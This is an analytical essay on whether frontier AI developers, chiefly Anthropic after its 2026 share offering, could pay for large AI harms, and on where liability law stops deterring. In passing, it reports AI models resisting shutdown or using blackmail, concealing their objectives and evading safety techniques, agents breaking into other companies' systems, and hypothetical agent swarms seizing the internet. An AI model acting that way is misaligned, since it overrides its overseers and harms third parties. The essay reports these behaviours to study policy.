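Courts usually respect the legal separation between a company and its owners. Judges ignore it only where the owner has abused the corporate form, for instance to commit fraud (Akey and Appel 2020, *The Limits of Limited Liability*). Choosing a subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are normal parts of ownership. In a 1966 case about a cab company that had split its taxis among separate corporations, the court refused to hold the owner liable merely because those corporations had too little money.

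A company can also have another firm do the dangerous work. After an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the French company Elf Aquitaine began giving up ownership of its oil before it was shipped to American refineries. An AI developer could leave the riskiest uses of its models to small firms that license them, though it could still be liable for its own conduct in building them.

### Managers and researchers

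Managers and employees, rather than shareholders, usually decide how carefully a company tests its product, and they have different things to lose. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that managers can't spread their careers across many companies as shareholders spread their savings. A manager whose job and reputation depend on one company may be more cautious than its owners would like. But bankruptcy doesn't always cost managers their jobs, and they care little about harm that would appear ten or twenty years later, after they have left, unless it already affects the share price. Their lack of concern for distant harm matters less for a disaster that could follow soon after a model's release.

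Pay can make managers either more or less cautious. Suppose that a share in the $1 trillion developer costs $100 and the risky release would raise it to $105 if it succeeded. An employee who owns shares could gain $5 or lose $100 on each. An employee with an option to buy at $100 that expires soon could gain $5 but would lose nothing if the share became worthless, so she would favour the release however small its chance of success. If her option let her buy at $20, she would have $80 to lose, and her incentives would be much closer to a shareholder's. Anyone who has already sold some shares keeps that money whatever happens.

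A founder who owns 5% of the company takes 5% of the gains and 5% of the owners' losses, so the bet offers him the same ratio of gains to losses as it offers any other shareholder. But if those shares are nearly all he owns, he may refuse a bet that an investment fund would accept, because losing them would hurt him more than losing one of its hundreds of holdings would hurt the fund.

In principle, an employee whose own negligence injures a stranger is personally liable. Victims usually sue the employer, because it is liable for what employees do at work and has more money. Companies commonly promise to cover their senior managers' legal costs and buy insurance for them. Even without that protection, a researcher's savings would cover very little of the harm from a catastrophe, though the threat of losing them might still matter a great deal to the researcher.

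### Evidence from polluting companies

Akey and Appel tested what happens when a parent company becomes less exposed to its subsidiaries' debts. The American Superfund law of 1980 lets the Environmental Protection Agency charge the cost of cleaning up a toxic site to whoever owned or operated it. Some federal appeals courts held a parent company liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to, while others required abuse of the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broad tests, so a parent now pays only if it ran the plant itself or abused the corporate form.

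The ruling gave new protection to the parents of plants in some parts of the country and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using emissions reports from the plants of 6,953 parent companies. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent and others that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, plants whose parents gained protection released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes. Output and employment did not change measurably, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they took less care.

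Other results fit the theory. Pollution rose mainly at subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, and at those whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. It also rose mainly where executives' pay increased with share-price volatility, as option pay does. Shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing. Plants report their own emissions, but an official audit found that most industries' figures were within 3% of the auditors' estimates.

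This is good evidence that companies respond to how much of the harm they would have to pay for. It is weaker evidence of how strongly an AI developer would respond. Plants pollute routinely and measurably, and the average Superfund cleanup cost $43 million, while nobody has seen how a company behaves when it could cause a multi-trillion-dollar disaster. The ruling also changed liability only under the Superfund law. Under ordinary tort law, the parent of an AI company already has the narrower exposure unless it directs the risky work. The closest match to the companies studied is a large technology company with a separate AI subsidiary. An independent developer such as Anthropic has no parent to protect, though its shareholders have limited liability. The finding that weaker companies responded more probably carries over, because the owners of a weak AI company would also keep the gains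 from a risk while bearing only part of the losses.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined a more drastic response, in which companies shed dangerous work altogether. They studied hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which can leave a company facing large claims but with plenty of time to avoid them. Small firms entered hazardous industries at an unusually high rate between 1967 and 1980. Che and Spier report that the study attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies handing over their risky activities.

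That figure calls for caution because, as Hansmann and Kraakman note, the study does not separate independent small firms from subsidiaries of large ones. Other evidence is mixed. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* uses regressions based on differences between states' pollution laws and finds that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have moved into riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow. Another study found that the oil industry brought more of its operations in-house as liability increased.

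The pattern of fragmentation into small firms also fits frontier developers poorly. Training the most capable models takes enormous amounts of money, which a tiny firm with few assets would struggle to raise. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that limited liability can make a company grow too large, rather than stay too small, when it faces a small chance of damages far beyond its value and growth makes an accident disproportionately more likely. Fragmentation seems more likely among the companies that build products on frontier models.

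### Making shareholders pay in proportion to their holdings

Hansmann and Kraakman propose ending limited liability for torts but keeping it for ordinary debts. Lenders and suppliers can charge more for the risk of not being paid, but strangers whom a company injures have no chance to negotiate. Once the company's assets ran out, each shareholder would owe a share of the remaining damages in proportion to her holding. In their example, a hotel fire leaves $200 million in damages unpaid. An investor with 5% of the hotel company would owe $10 million, even if the other owners had no money. Under partnership law she could owe the whole $200 million, so each shareholder's risk would depend on how rich the others were.

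The debt would stay with whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims, when managers learned that claims were very likely, or when the company dissolved without a successor, whichever came first. This rule is meant to stop people from selling their shares to someone penniless as soon as trouble appears.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that most shareholders could afford this. They doubted that even a catastrophic judgment would exceed a public company's value by more than about five times that value. At five times, an investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in the company would owe $25,000. The $10 trillion disaster would leave $9 trillion unpaid, nine times the developer's value, and the same investor would owe $45,000. Shareholders would have to sell other assets on a huge scale, when the disaster itself might have depressed prices.

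The rule could still prevent much of the harm even if collection were poor. If owners expected to pay only half of that $9 trillion, they would have $5.5 trillion at stake, and the developer would spend $4.7 billion on care instead of $3.0 billion. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $1.8 billion.

Che and Spier object that most outside shareholders are passive. Investors who might have to pay damages would demand a larger share of the company, leaving the founder with a smaller stake and less reason to be careful. Hansmann and Kraakman had answered a similar worry by saying that managers respond to share prices, which would fall if investors bore the full cost of accidents. Even if managers ignored the share price, they argued, investors would put less money into dangerous companies. Lower investment could matter a great deal for frontier AI, which depends on raising large sums,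 and it would address the tendency of judgment-proof companies to do too much of a dangerous activity.

Enforcement is the harder problem. Janet Cooper Alexander argued that Congress might be able to adopt unlimited shareholder liability, but a state could not do so on its own because its courts would lack power over many out-of-state shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman replied to her in *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*. Grundfest (1992), in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability*, objected that shares would end up with investors in countries that would not enforce the debt. Hansmann and Kraakman had themselves thought evasion was probably a more serious problem with their proposal than any damage to the stock market.

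LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by having plaintiffs sue far fewer people. His proposed federal statute would make the people or companies that control a business liable for its torts, and one lawsuit would usually be enough. Liability would fall on whoever was in control when the wrongful act took place, so they could not escape it by selling the company before the accident. Foreign owners would have to accept the authority of American courts, and anyone who left a judgment unpaid could not do business in the United States. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company's actions* favours a narrower exception to limited liability for controllers in Canada, which judges could create without a statute.

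For AI, a rule like LoPucki's would have the most effect where a large company controls a developer through a subsidiary, because the parent's whole value could be used to pay the claim. A founder's fortune would add little to what victims recover, since even $100 billion is only 1% of a $10 trillion harm. But the prospect of losing that fortune might weigh heavily on the person deciding whether to release a model.

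## What AI developers and their insurers could pay today

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts to do so. Google and Meta have long published theirs, but they earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic's accounts are the first to show how much a company that does little except develop frontier AI could pay. The company could pay its 2025 copyright settlement more than 150 times over, but if one of its models caused a million deaths, its cash would cover about 2% of the harm.

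### Anthropic's cash and market value

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Its total assets came to $147.4 billion, so almost everything it owned was money that a court could hand to victims. The share offering then nearly doubled that sum. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. About $2 billion of the proceeds went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares, and $91.6 billion went to the company. Partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia bought another $26 billion of shares privately, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes. Added to the June figure, this makes about $249 billion, before bankers' fees and before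 anything the company has earned or spent since June. (Earlier reports of $107 billion raised leave out the extra shares that the banks running the sale later bought under an option.)

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*, value the company at roughly $1.5 trillion at the offer price, including shares that staff and others have the right to acquire later. With the same share count, the closing price implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. The $2 trillion figure in some reports is based on the opening price of $111.50.

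Only about a seventh of the $1.75 trillion is cash. The rest is what investors expect Anthropic to earn in the future, and their view changes quickly. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz mention valuations of $2 trillion a few months before the sale and $1.1 trillion at the worst of the autumn fall in technology shares, though Anthropic had suffered no disaster in between.

The company's reported losses are a poor guide to what it could pay. A News reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the company had revenue of $33.2 billion and a net loss of $104 billion. But $94.3 billion of that loss came from revaluing financing agreements, mainly convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and the company recorded the increase as a loss. Its operating loss was about $1.3 billion.

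In a bankruptcy, any lender who had not yet exchanged the notes for shares would also compete with victims for the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi argues that investors should treat the notes as already converted. If that is right, the notes would not reduce what victims receive.

Suppliers could claim much more. Anthropic has commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, citing the filing of 2 November. More than $70 billion falls due within twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and roughly as much again by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* counts a further $150–175 billion of possible payments, which the total excludes because the contracts fix no sum. Anthropic can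 get out of some of these commitments. For example, it can cancel a lease of computing power from SpaceX from 2027 with 90 days' notice, though Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, contrast that lease with longer contracts such as a $110 billion deal with Amazon that lasts until 2036.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, these suppliers could claim their losses on the broken contracts, which would be less than the full price because they could rent the computers to someone else. If the suppliers claimed $300 billion and victims claimed $1 trillion, the $249 billion would pay both groups about 19 cents on the dollar, and the victims would get about $192 billion. The suppliers would take nearly a quarter of the money, whereas ordinary creditors took almost none in the earlier bankruptcy example.

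Lawsuits also take years, and the cash may be gone by the time a plaintiff wins. On 31 October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. That is more than its computing bill for the next twelve months, but the bill will grow, and Anthropic has staff and other costs too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* argues that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. A plaintiff who wins in 2030 might therefore face a company several times richer than it is today, or one that has spent most of its $249 billion on computers.

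Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people its conduct affects as well as those of its stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That duty might make the company more careful, but it does not entitle injured third parties to more money.

### Paying more than the cash in hand

A judgment larger than a company's cash does not necessarily bankrupt it, because the company can borrow, sell shares or other property, or pay in instalments. BP did most of these after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an explosion on a drilling rig killed eleven workers and oil ran into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. BP's shares lost about half their value in two months, and by 2018 it put the total cost at about $65 billion. It sold oilfields and other assets and agreed to spread its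 largest government settlement over as long as 18 years.

Anthropic has few assets to sell, so it would depend on investors. If a court ordered it to pay $400 billion, it would use its $249 billion and need another $151 billion. If the company had been worth $1.75 trillion before the judgment, investors could provide that money for about a tenth of the shares. If the incident behind the judgment had cut its value to $500 billion, they would want about 60%. If its value had fallen below $400 billion, nobody would invest, because the company would owe more than it was worth.

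Anthropic's ability to pay a very large judgment depends on whether its customers stay after the incident. Muppidi and Hirsch note that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to 30 September 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. Customers might forgive a single bad bug, but they would be less likely to forgive an incident that showed Anthropic could not control its models. If they left, the company would have much less to pay with, even if the bug would have done the same damage.

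### OpenAI, the large parents and a start-up

OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that valued it at about $852 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May, citing the company's March announcement. What OpenAI could pay now is harder to estimate because outsiders cannot see how much of that money remains. The company postponed its own share offering after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the week of Anthropic's offering, California sued OpenAI over the attack, WGCU reports. OpenAI would probably struggle to pay an award in that case only if it reached tens of billions of dollars.

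Google is in the strongest position to pay. Understanding AI found that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Unlike Anthropic, Google also makes large profits. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024 and could have paid BP's whole bill from eight months of that profit. Meta held less cash than Anthropic in June but earned about $62 billion in 2024.

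SpaceX merged in February 2026 with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Its June share offering raised $75 billion, excluding additional shares, at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). In mid-November its shares were trading near the offer price. In all of these groups, limited liability could prevent victims from collecting from the parent company. Limited liability also protects Google, which owns part of Anthropic, from Anthropic's debts.

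Many smaller companies that train models or build products on them have almost nothing by comparison. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. If a start-up with $10 million in the bank bought the largest policy and it covered the claim, victims could collect $60 million instead of $10 million.

### What insurance adds for the large developers

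The same $50 million policy would add 0.02% to Anthropic's cash. A large developer also has general liability and cyber policies and could buy AI cover from several insurers, but the specialist market is still tiny. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says in a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. Trout's ceiling of about $20 billion for one company is 400 times Munich Re's limit, but it is an estimate of what the industry could one day supply.

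Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement it had to file before selling shares, goes further, warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review. Lawyers list almost every danger they can think of in these warnings, partly to protect the company from lawsuits by its own shareholders, so the passage is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But its description of the insurance market agrees with what insurers say.

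*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller claim, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement equalled about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 the company took in that much about every eight days, so the gap hardly matters to it now, though a smaller company might not have survived it. Sellers also notes that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit, so a lawsuit against someone else could end up costing Anthropic money.

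Insurers have also begun to remove AI from ordinary business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has protested to insurers and says it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions.

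The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers now cover falls under policies that neither include nor exclude AI by name. Wider use of AI exclusions could therefore remove most of the existing cover without anyone cancelling a policy. How much cover an exclusion removes also depends on its wording. An exclusion of claims "for" AI errors is fairly narrow, while an exclusion of any loss "arising out of" AI output could apply to an accident in which AI played only a small part.

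Specialist AI policies fill some of these gaps but have their own limits. Bloomberg Law finds that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most frontier models. A hospital or bank left uninsured after an AI accident would have more reason to sue the developer.

The AI insurance market may grow. National Law Review compares it with cyber insurance, where insurers first covered losses unintentionally, then excluded them, and finally sold separate policies. But even if the market grew to a hundred times Munich Re's limit, it would offer $5 billion, about 2% of what Anthropic could already pay from its own cash. Proposals to make insurance compulsory would face the same shortage.

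### Four sizes of harm

The smallest harm compared here is an outage that costs $5 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The next smallest harm is BP's $65 billion. An outage costing $1 trillion would be nearly 200 times the CrowdStrike estimate and roughly 3% of annual American output.

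The largest harm, a million deaths, comes to about $13 trillion if each death is valued at about $13 million, in line with the Department of Transportation's recent figures. American government agencies value safety measures using a figure like this, called the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will give up to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

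| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Meta, SpaceX | Start-up with $60m, including insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, $5bn | Yes, with 2% of its cash | Yes | Yes | 1.2% of it |
| BP's oil spill, $65bn | Yes, with about a quarter of its cash | Probably | Google yes; Meta and SpaceX probably, over several years | 0.1% of it |
| Outage, $1tn | A quarter from cash; the rest only if investors still believed in it | Probably not: more than its March value | Google perhaps, over a decade or more; Meta and SpaceX doubtful | Almost none |
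| One million deaths, $13tn | 2% from cash; at most 13% at its November value | At most 7% at its March value | No | Almost none |

The sums in the first column measure harm, and a court might award much less. In an outage, businesses mostly lose sales and time. Under American negligence law, people who have no contract with the developer generally cannot recover purely financial losses, and customers have usually signed contracts that limit their claims. If Anthropic had to pay for only a tenth of the harm from a trillion-dollar outage, it could do so in cash. Its incentive to prevent the outage would still be far too weak, but because of the law on financial losses, so having more cash would not help.

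The gap is smaller for deaths because courts mostly award the income and support a family has lost, plus sums for grief or suffering in some states, rather than the value of a statistical life. Even at $1 million a death, a million deaths would still come to $1 trillion. Anthropic could pay each family about $249,000 from its cash if no other creditor took a share.

Fortune ran headlines on 17 and 18 November 2026 about four major American systems breaking within six days. According to one, the White House was "starting to admit" that rogue AI was attacking banks and airlines. Another pointed to a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a system with traffic. The headlines do not establish what caused the outages, whose software was involved, how much anyone lost or whether anyone has claimed damages. Until those facts are known, the outages are not evidence of whether developers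 can pay, and a victim cannot tell which developer, if any, to sue.

### Where the large developers become judgment-proof

The large AI developers are not judgment-proof for ordinary harms. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI could each pay for a stolen bank login, a wrongful death or a botched software update that cost billions. If liability fails to make them careful about such harms, inability to pay is not the reason.

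Anthropic could pay about $180 billion today and still meet its computing commitments for the next twelve months, even if it earned nothing. To pay more, it would have to break contracts or raise money. Somewhere in the hundreds of billions, its ability to pay would depend on how much of its business had survived the incident, and it could not pay a judgment above its market value of about $1.75 trillion. OpenAI would probably reach its limits sooner, because it was worth about half as much in March. Google could pay more because it can draw on its profits year after year, but $1 trillion would take ten years of profit at the 2024 level. The start-up could pay at most $60 million, and a single serious accident could cause more damage than that.

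These limits fall within the range of industry estimates. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens, and perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers have a reason to make the danger sound large because they sell policies. Anthropic could pay the low end of that range from its cash, but it would need investors to rescue it at the high end.

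## Harms that leave no plaintiff, court or payout

A disaster that killed a million people would ruin Anthropic, but the victims' families could still sue, and a bankruptcy judge could still divide up the company's assets. Some of the disasters that AI developers worry about could destroy the courts or kill everyone who might sue. The developer would then pay nothing, even if it had $2 trillion.

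### Sorting harms by what fails

Victims can collect compensation only if someone has the money, a court can make them pay it, and the victims or their heirs are alive to claim it. As a disaster gets worse, these conditions tend to fail in that order. The table sorts harms by how many of these conditions have failed.

| The harm goes beyond | What fails | Example | Would more money improve deterrence? |
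|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer's own assets | A start-up with $60m causes a $1bn loss | Yes |
| Private payers | Insurers, parent companies and investors as well | A million deaths, $13tn | Yes, though only a government could cover most of it |
| The courts | The state's power to enforce a judgment | AI agents take lasting control of banks and government networks | No |
| All claimants | Everyone who could sue | Human extinction | No |

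When a harm exceeds what the developer or private payers can pay, the developer still expects to lose something, so liability makes it take some care, but too little. Larger reserves, more insurance or a liable parent company would all help.

The largest harm a developer can pay for changes with its market value. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the company's value fell to a little over $1 trillion within days of its listing, so it could no longer have paid a $1.5 trillion judgment that investors could have financed on the first day.

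Governments would probably help the victims of a harm too large for private payers to cover, whether or not they had promised to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that no government can credibly refuse relief after a major disaster. This relief compensates victims but does not deter the developer unless the developer has paid for the cover beforehand. Trout adds in a footnote that an existential catastrophe would leave governments judgment-proof too.

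If a harm leaves no court or no claimant, the developer's expected liability is zero however much it owns. Compulsory insurance wouldn't change that. An insurer could charge a dollar for a policy that promises $10 trillion if humanity goes extinct, because nobody could ever make a claim. Insurers have more to fear from disasters that leave their customers alive, although the Law360 headline *Anthropic 'Existential Risk' Alert Could Rock Insurance Market* suggests that they should worry about Anthropic's warnings of extinction. Fines, prison sentences and every other penalty that comes after the event fail for the same reason, so only measures that act on the developer before the disaster can help.

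If a model could cause either a $50 billion accident or human extinction, its developer could still be sued over the accident. Only the extinction risk adds nothing to what the developer expects to pay in damages.

### Liability can favour the more dangerous design

Suppose a developer with $200 billion in reachable assets can build its next model in two ways that cost the same and would earn the same. Design A has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion harm. Design B has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and otherwise does no harm. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $500 million if it builds A and nothing if it builds B. Liability alone therefore favours B, and the company would spend up to $500 million more to build B instead of A.

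B's expected death toll is eight million. If A's $50 billion harm consisted entirely of deaths, valued at $13 million each, A's expected toll would be about 38.

Giving the company more money doesn't correct the choice. With $10 trillion it would still expect to pay $0.5 billion under A and nothing under B. With $20 billion it would expect to pay $0.2 billion under A, so it would have less reason to choose B. Rules that make developers richer or better insured therefore give them more reason to prevent disasters like A, but where reducing one kind of risk increases the other, the same rules can also give a company more reason to choose B.

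The owners would lose their company in an extinction too, but that expected loss is too small to reverse the result. If the company's market value is also $200 billion, a 0.1% chance of losing it costs them $0.2 billion on average, less than the $0.5 billion they save in expected liability.

A negligence rule would push the company towards B less strongly, because a company that built A with due care would owe nothing. But after an accident with A, the victims could still argue that a careful developer would have chosen B, and the company would have to convince a court that B was worse because it risked a disaster that had never happened.

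A developer could face a similar choice in practice if its model sometimes misbehaved in ways that customers notice, for example by breaking into other companies' systems. The developer could keep the model easy to inspect and accept some embarrassing incidents while it looks for the cause. Or it could train the model until the incidents stop, and risk only making the misbehaviour harder to see. The second option brings fewer lawsuits. The risk of hidden misbehaviour is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has admitted that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline as a result (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

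The example assumes that reducing A's risk does not also reduce B's. Often the same precaution would reduce both, and then lawsuits over small accidents also protect against the large one. Weil's near-miss damages rely on such a link. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that they would not work for an uninsurable risk that is unlikely to produce near misses, and that developers would then have too little reason to reduce it. Design B is the extreme case, because it does no harm until it kills everyone.

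### Developers would die too

The people who build design B would die in the disaster along with everyone else. A lawsuit could take a founder's money, but extinction would kill her and her children. The claim that developers have nothing to lose therefore seems odd, and extinction might look like the one harm that courts don't need to deter.

Their own deaths count too, but for much less than the whole harm. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. Suppose the company in the example has as many and values each life at $13 million, as a government agency would. A 0.1% chance of losing them all then counts as $69 million. Adding the owners' $200 million makes $269 million, well short of the $500 million that B saves. The employees are about one in 1.5 million of the people B would kill, and self-preservation gives the company no reason to count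 the others. Jason Matheny argued in 2007, in a passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), that markets neglect extinction risk because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from spending money to reduce it.

Very rich founders may put a much higher price on their own lives. If seven founders had $10 billion each, and each would give up 1% of it to avoid a 0.1% chance of death, that would add $700 million to the cost of B, and the company would choose A. So self-preservation can change the company's choice when choosing A means giving up little profit. If B were expected to earn $1 billion more than A, the same founders would choose B, for an extra $125 per expected death.

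Developers may also think the risk is small when it is still too large to accept. In the model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cared about everybody would accept a one-off risk of extinction in return for advanced AI only if the risk were below 0.28%. That limit depends on the model's assumptions, but a developer who put the risk at 1%, and sincerely thought that low, could be accepting several times too much risk. The limit rises to about 1.2% if nearly all the danger would come 50 years later. A 60-year-old executive who cared only about her own survival could ignore a danger that far off.

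Some people at frontier AI companies think the risk is much higher than 1% and continue their work. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put his estimate above 10% within the decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. These figures cover AI from every developer, so a person can believe them and still think that her own company adds little to the danger, or reduces it. That is a better explanation than money for why someone would accept a one in ten chance of death.

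Rivals make that belief easy to hold. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction, whoever runs it, and a developer thinks a rival is 90% likely to run it if the developer refuses. Refusing lowers the chance that the developer's own staff die only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.09%. If the developer thinks the rival is careless and would run the system at a 0.2% risk, refusing raises that chance to 0.18%, so self-preservation becomes a reason to go first. Two developers can both reason this way, though they can't both be right that the other is more careless.

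Anthropic's filing contains some of the same reasoning. On thezvi's reading, the company will voluntarily admit outside evaluators but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones.

The objection still has some force. A developer that believed a disaster was likely, close and within its power to prevent would have an overwhelming reason to stop, even if no court could hold it liable. Self-preservation also makes precautions that take little effort attractive, and it means that good evidence of danger can change what developers do without any change in the law. Rivals should also find it easier to reach an agreement, since each wants to survive. But all this depends on what developers believe. Liability, where it works, makes a company pay for harm it wrongly thought unlikely,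 and makes it consider harm to people it doesn't care about.

### Losing control without extinction

People could survive a disaster that no court could deal with. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If such a swarm did this and could not be removed, millions of people might have strong claims against the developer. To collect, they would need a working court, records of who owned what, banks that carried out the court's orders, and money that still bought something, most of which now depend on computer networks.

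A lawsuit would also not help anyone regain control of an AI system. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that its models could "resist shutdown" or turn to blackmail to stay in operation. A court has no power over such a system and can only order its developer to pay, but the developer may no longer control any assets worth seizing.

Whether anyone pays depends largely on how long the loss of control lasts. If engineers won the internet back after a month, the courts would reopen and could hear claims, though the harm would exceed what private parties could pay. If they never did, nobody would pay anything. In intermediate cases, expected liability is positive but tiny. If the disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, and there is a 10% chance that courts recover afterwards while the developer still has $10 billion, the developer's expected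 liability is $1 million for a disaster that might have cost many trillions. Courts in other countries might keep working throughout, but Weil points out that a judgment is hard to enforce if the developer has few assets where the victims live.

People, rather than AI systems, might be beyond the courts' reach. A government that used AI to seize or keep power would be unlikely to let its victims sue. Even in normal times, the law shields many governments from liability, and Weil expects officials to respond more to political incentives than to financial ones, so liability would deter much less if governments nationalised the leading laboratories. A private developer could also become too powerful to sue. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* quotes an Anthropic employee who, describing Amodei's beliefs, told a journalist that the company "might become more powerful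 than the government". This second-hand account of his beliefs is not evidence that it will happen.

Self-preservation is a weaker safeguard here than it is against extinction. A developer's leaders might expect to survive a loss of control, and they might end up richer and safer if the systems stayed loyal to them. If a design had a 0.1% chance of putting its owners beyond the law, that outcome would add nothing to their expected liability, and some owners might see it as a benefit.

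### Share prices leave extinction out

A falling share price can discipline a company even when lawsuits can't, because investors who expect trouble can profit by betting against the company. An investor who foresees a disaster that would ruin Anthropic can borrow a share, sell it for $83, and buy it back for almost nothing afterwards. Her sale pushes the price down before the disaster, and managers notice. If she foresees human extinction, she has no such incentive to sell, because she wouldn't be alive to collect the profit.

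The risk of extinction gives shareholders no financial reason to sell, either. Suppose that in a year a share will be worth $110 and a government bond $105 if humanity survives, and that there is a 10% chance it won't. Selling the share to buy the bond doesn't protect the investor, since both are worthless if everyone is dead, a point thezvi makes about Anthropic's own securities. If she cares only about the average return, she prefers the share whether the chance of extinction is 10% or zero. If there were instead a 10% chance of an accident that bankrupted only the company, the share would be worth $99 on average and she would buy the bond. The market, like the courts, therefore penalises design A but not design B.

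Extinction risk could still affect prices in general. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expected the world to end would save less and spend more now, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings. Higher rates lower the present value of every company's future profits, so a supermarket chain's shares would fall along with an AI developer's. If the developer made its models safer, both share prices would rise. Chow and colleagues conclude that high share prices at chipmakers and AI companies can reflect only the hope that AI goes well, and give no information about the risk that it goes badly.

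Interest rates are also an ambiguous signal. Under the same argument, rates rise if people expect AI to make them rich, so a high rate could mean that they expect either a boom or the end of the world. At the end of 2022, the American 30-year rate was 1.6% after inflation, which Chow and colleagues thought was too low for investors who expected either outcome within a few decades. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions even the link between growth and interest rates, because economic growth can take different forms.

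Chow and colleagues found almost no research on how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction. The nearest evidence comes from smaller threats. During the Cold War, people who thought nuclear war more likely saved less. During the Cuban missile crisis, shares in companies based in likely Soviet target cities did worse than others. The share-price finding fits the argument here, because an investor in a safe town could have lived to profit from selling those shares. Chow and colleagues trust studies of individuals more. In Malawi, for instance, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

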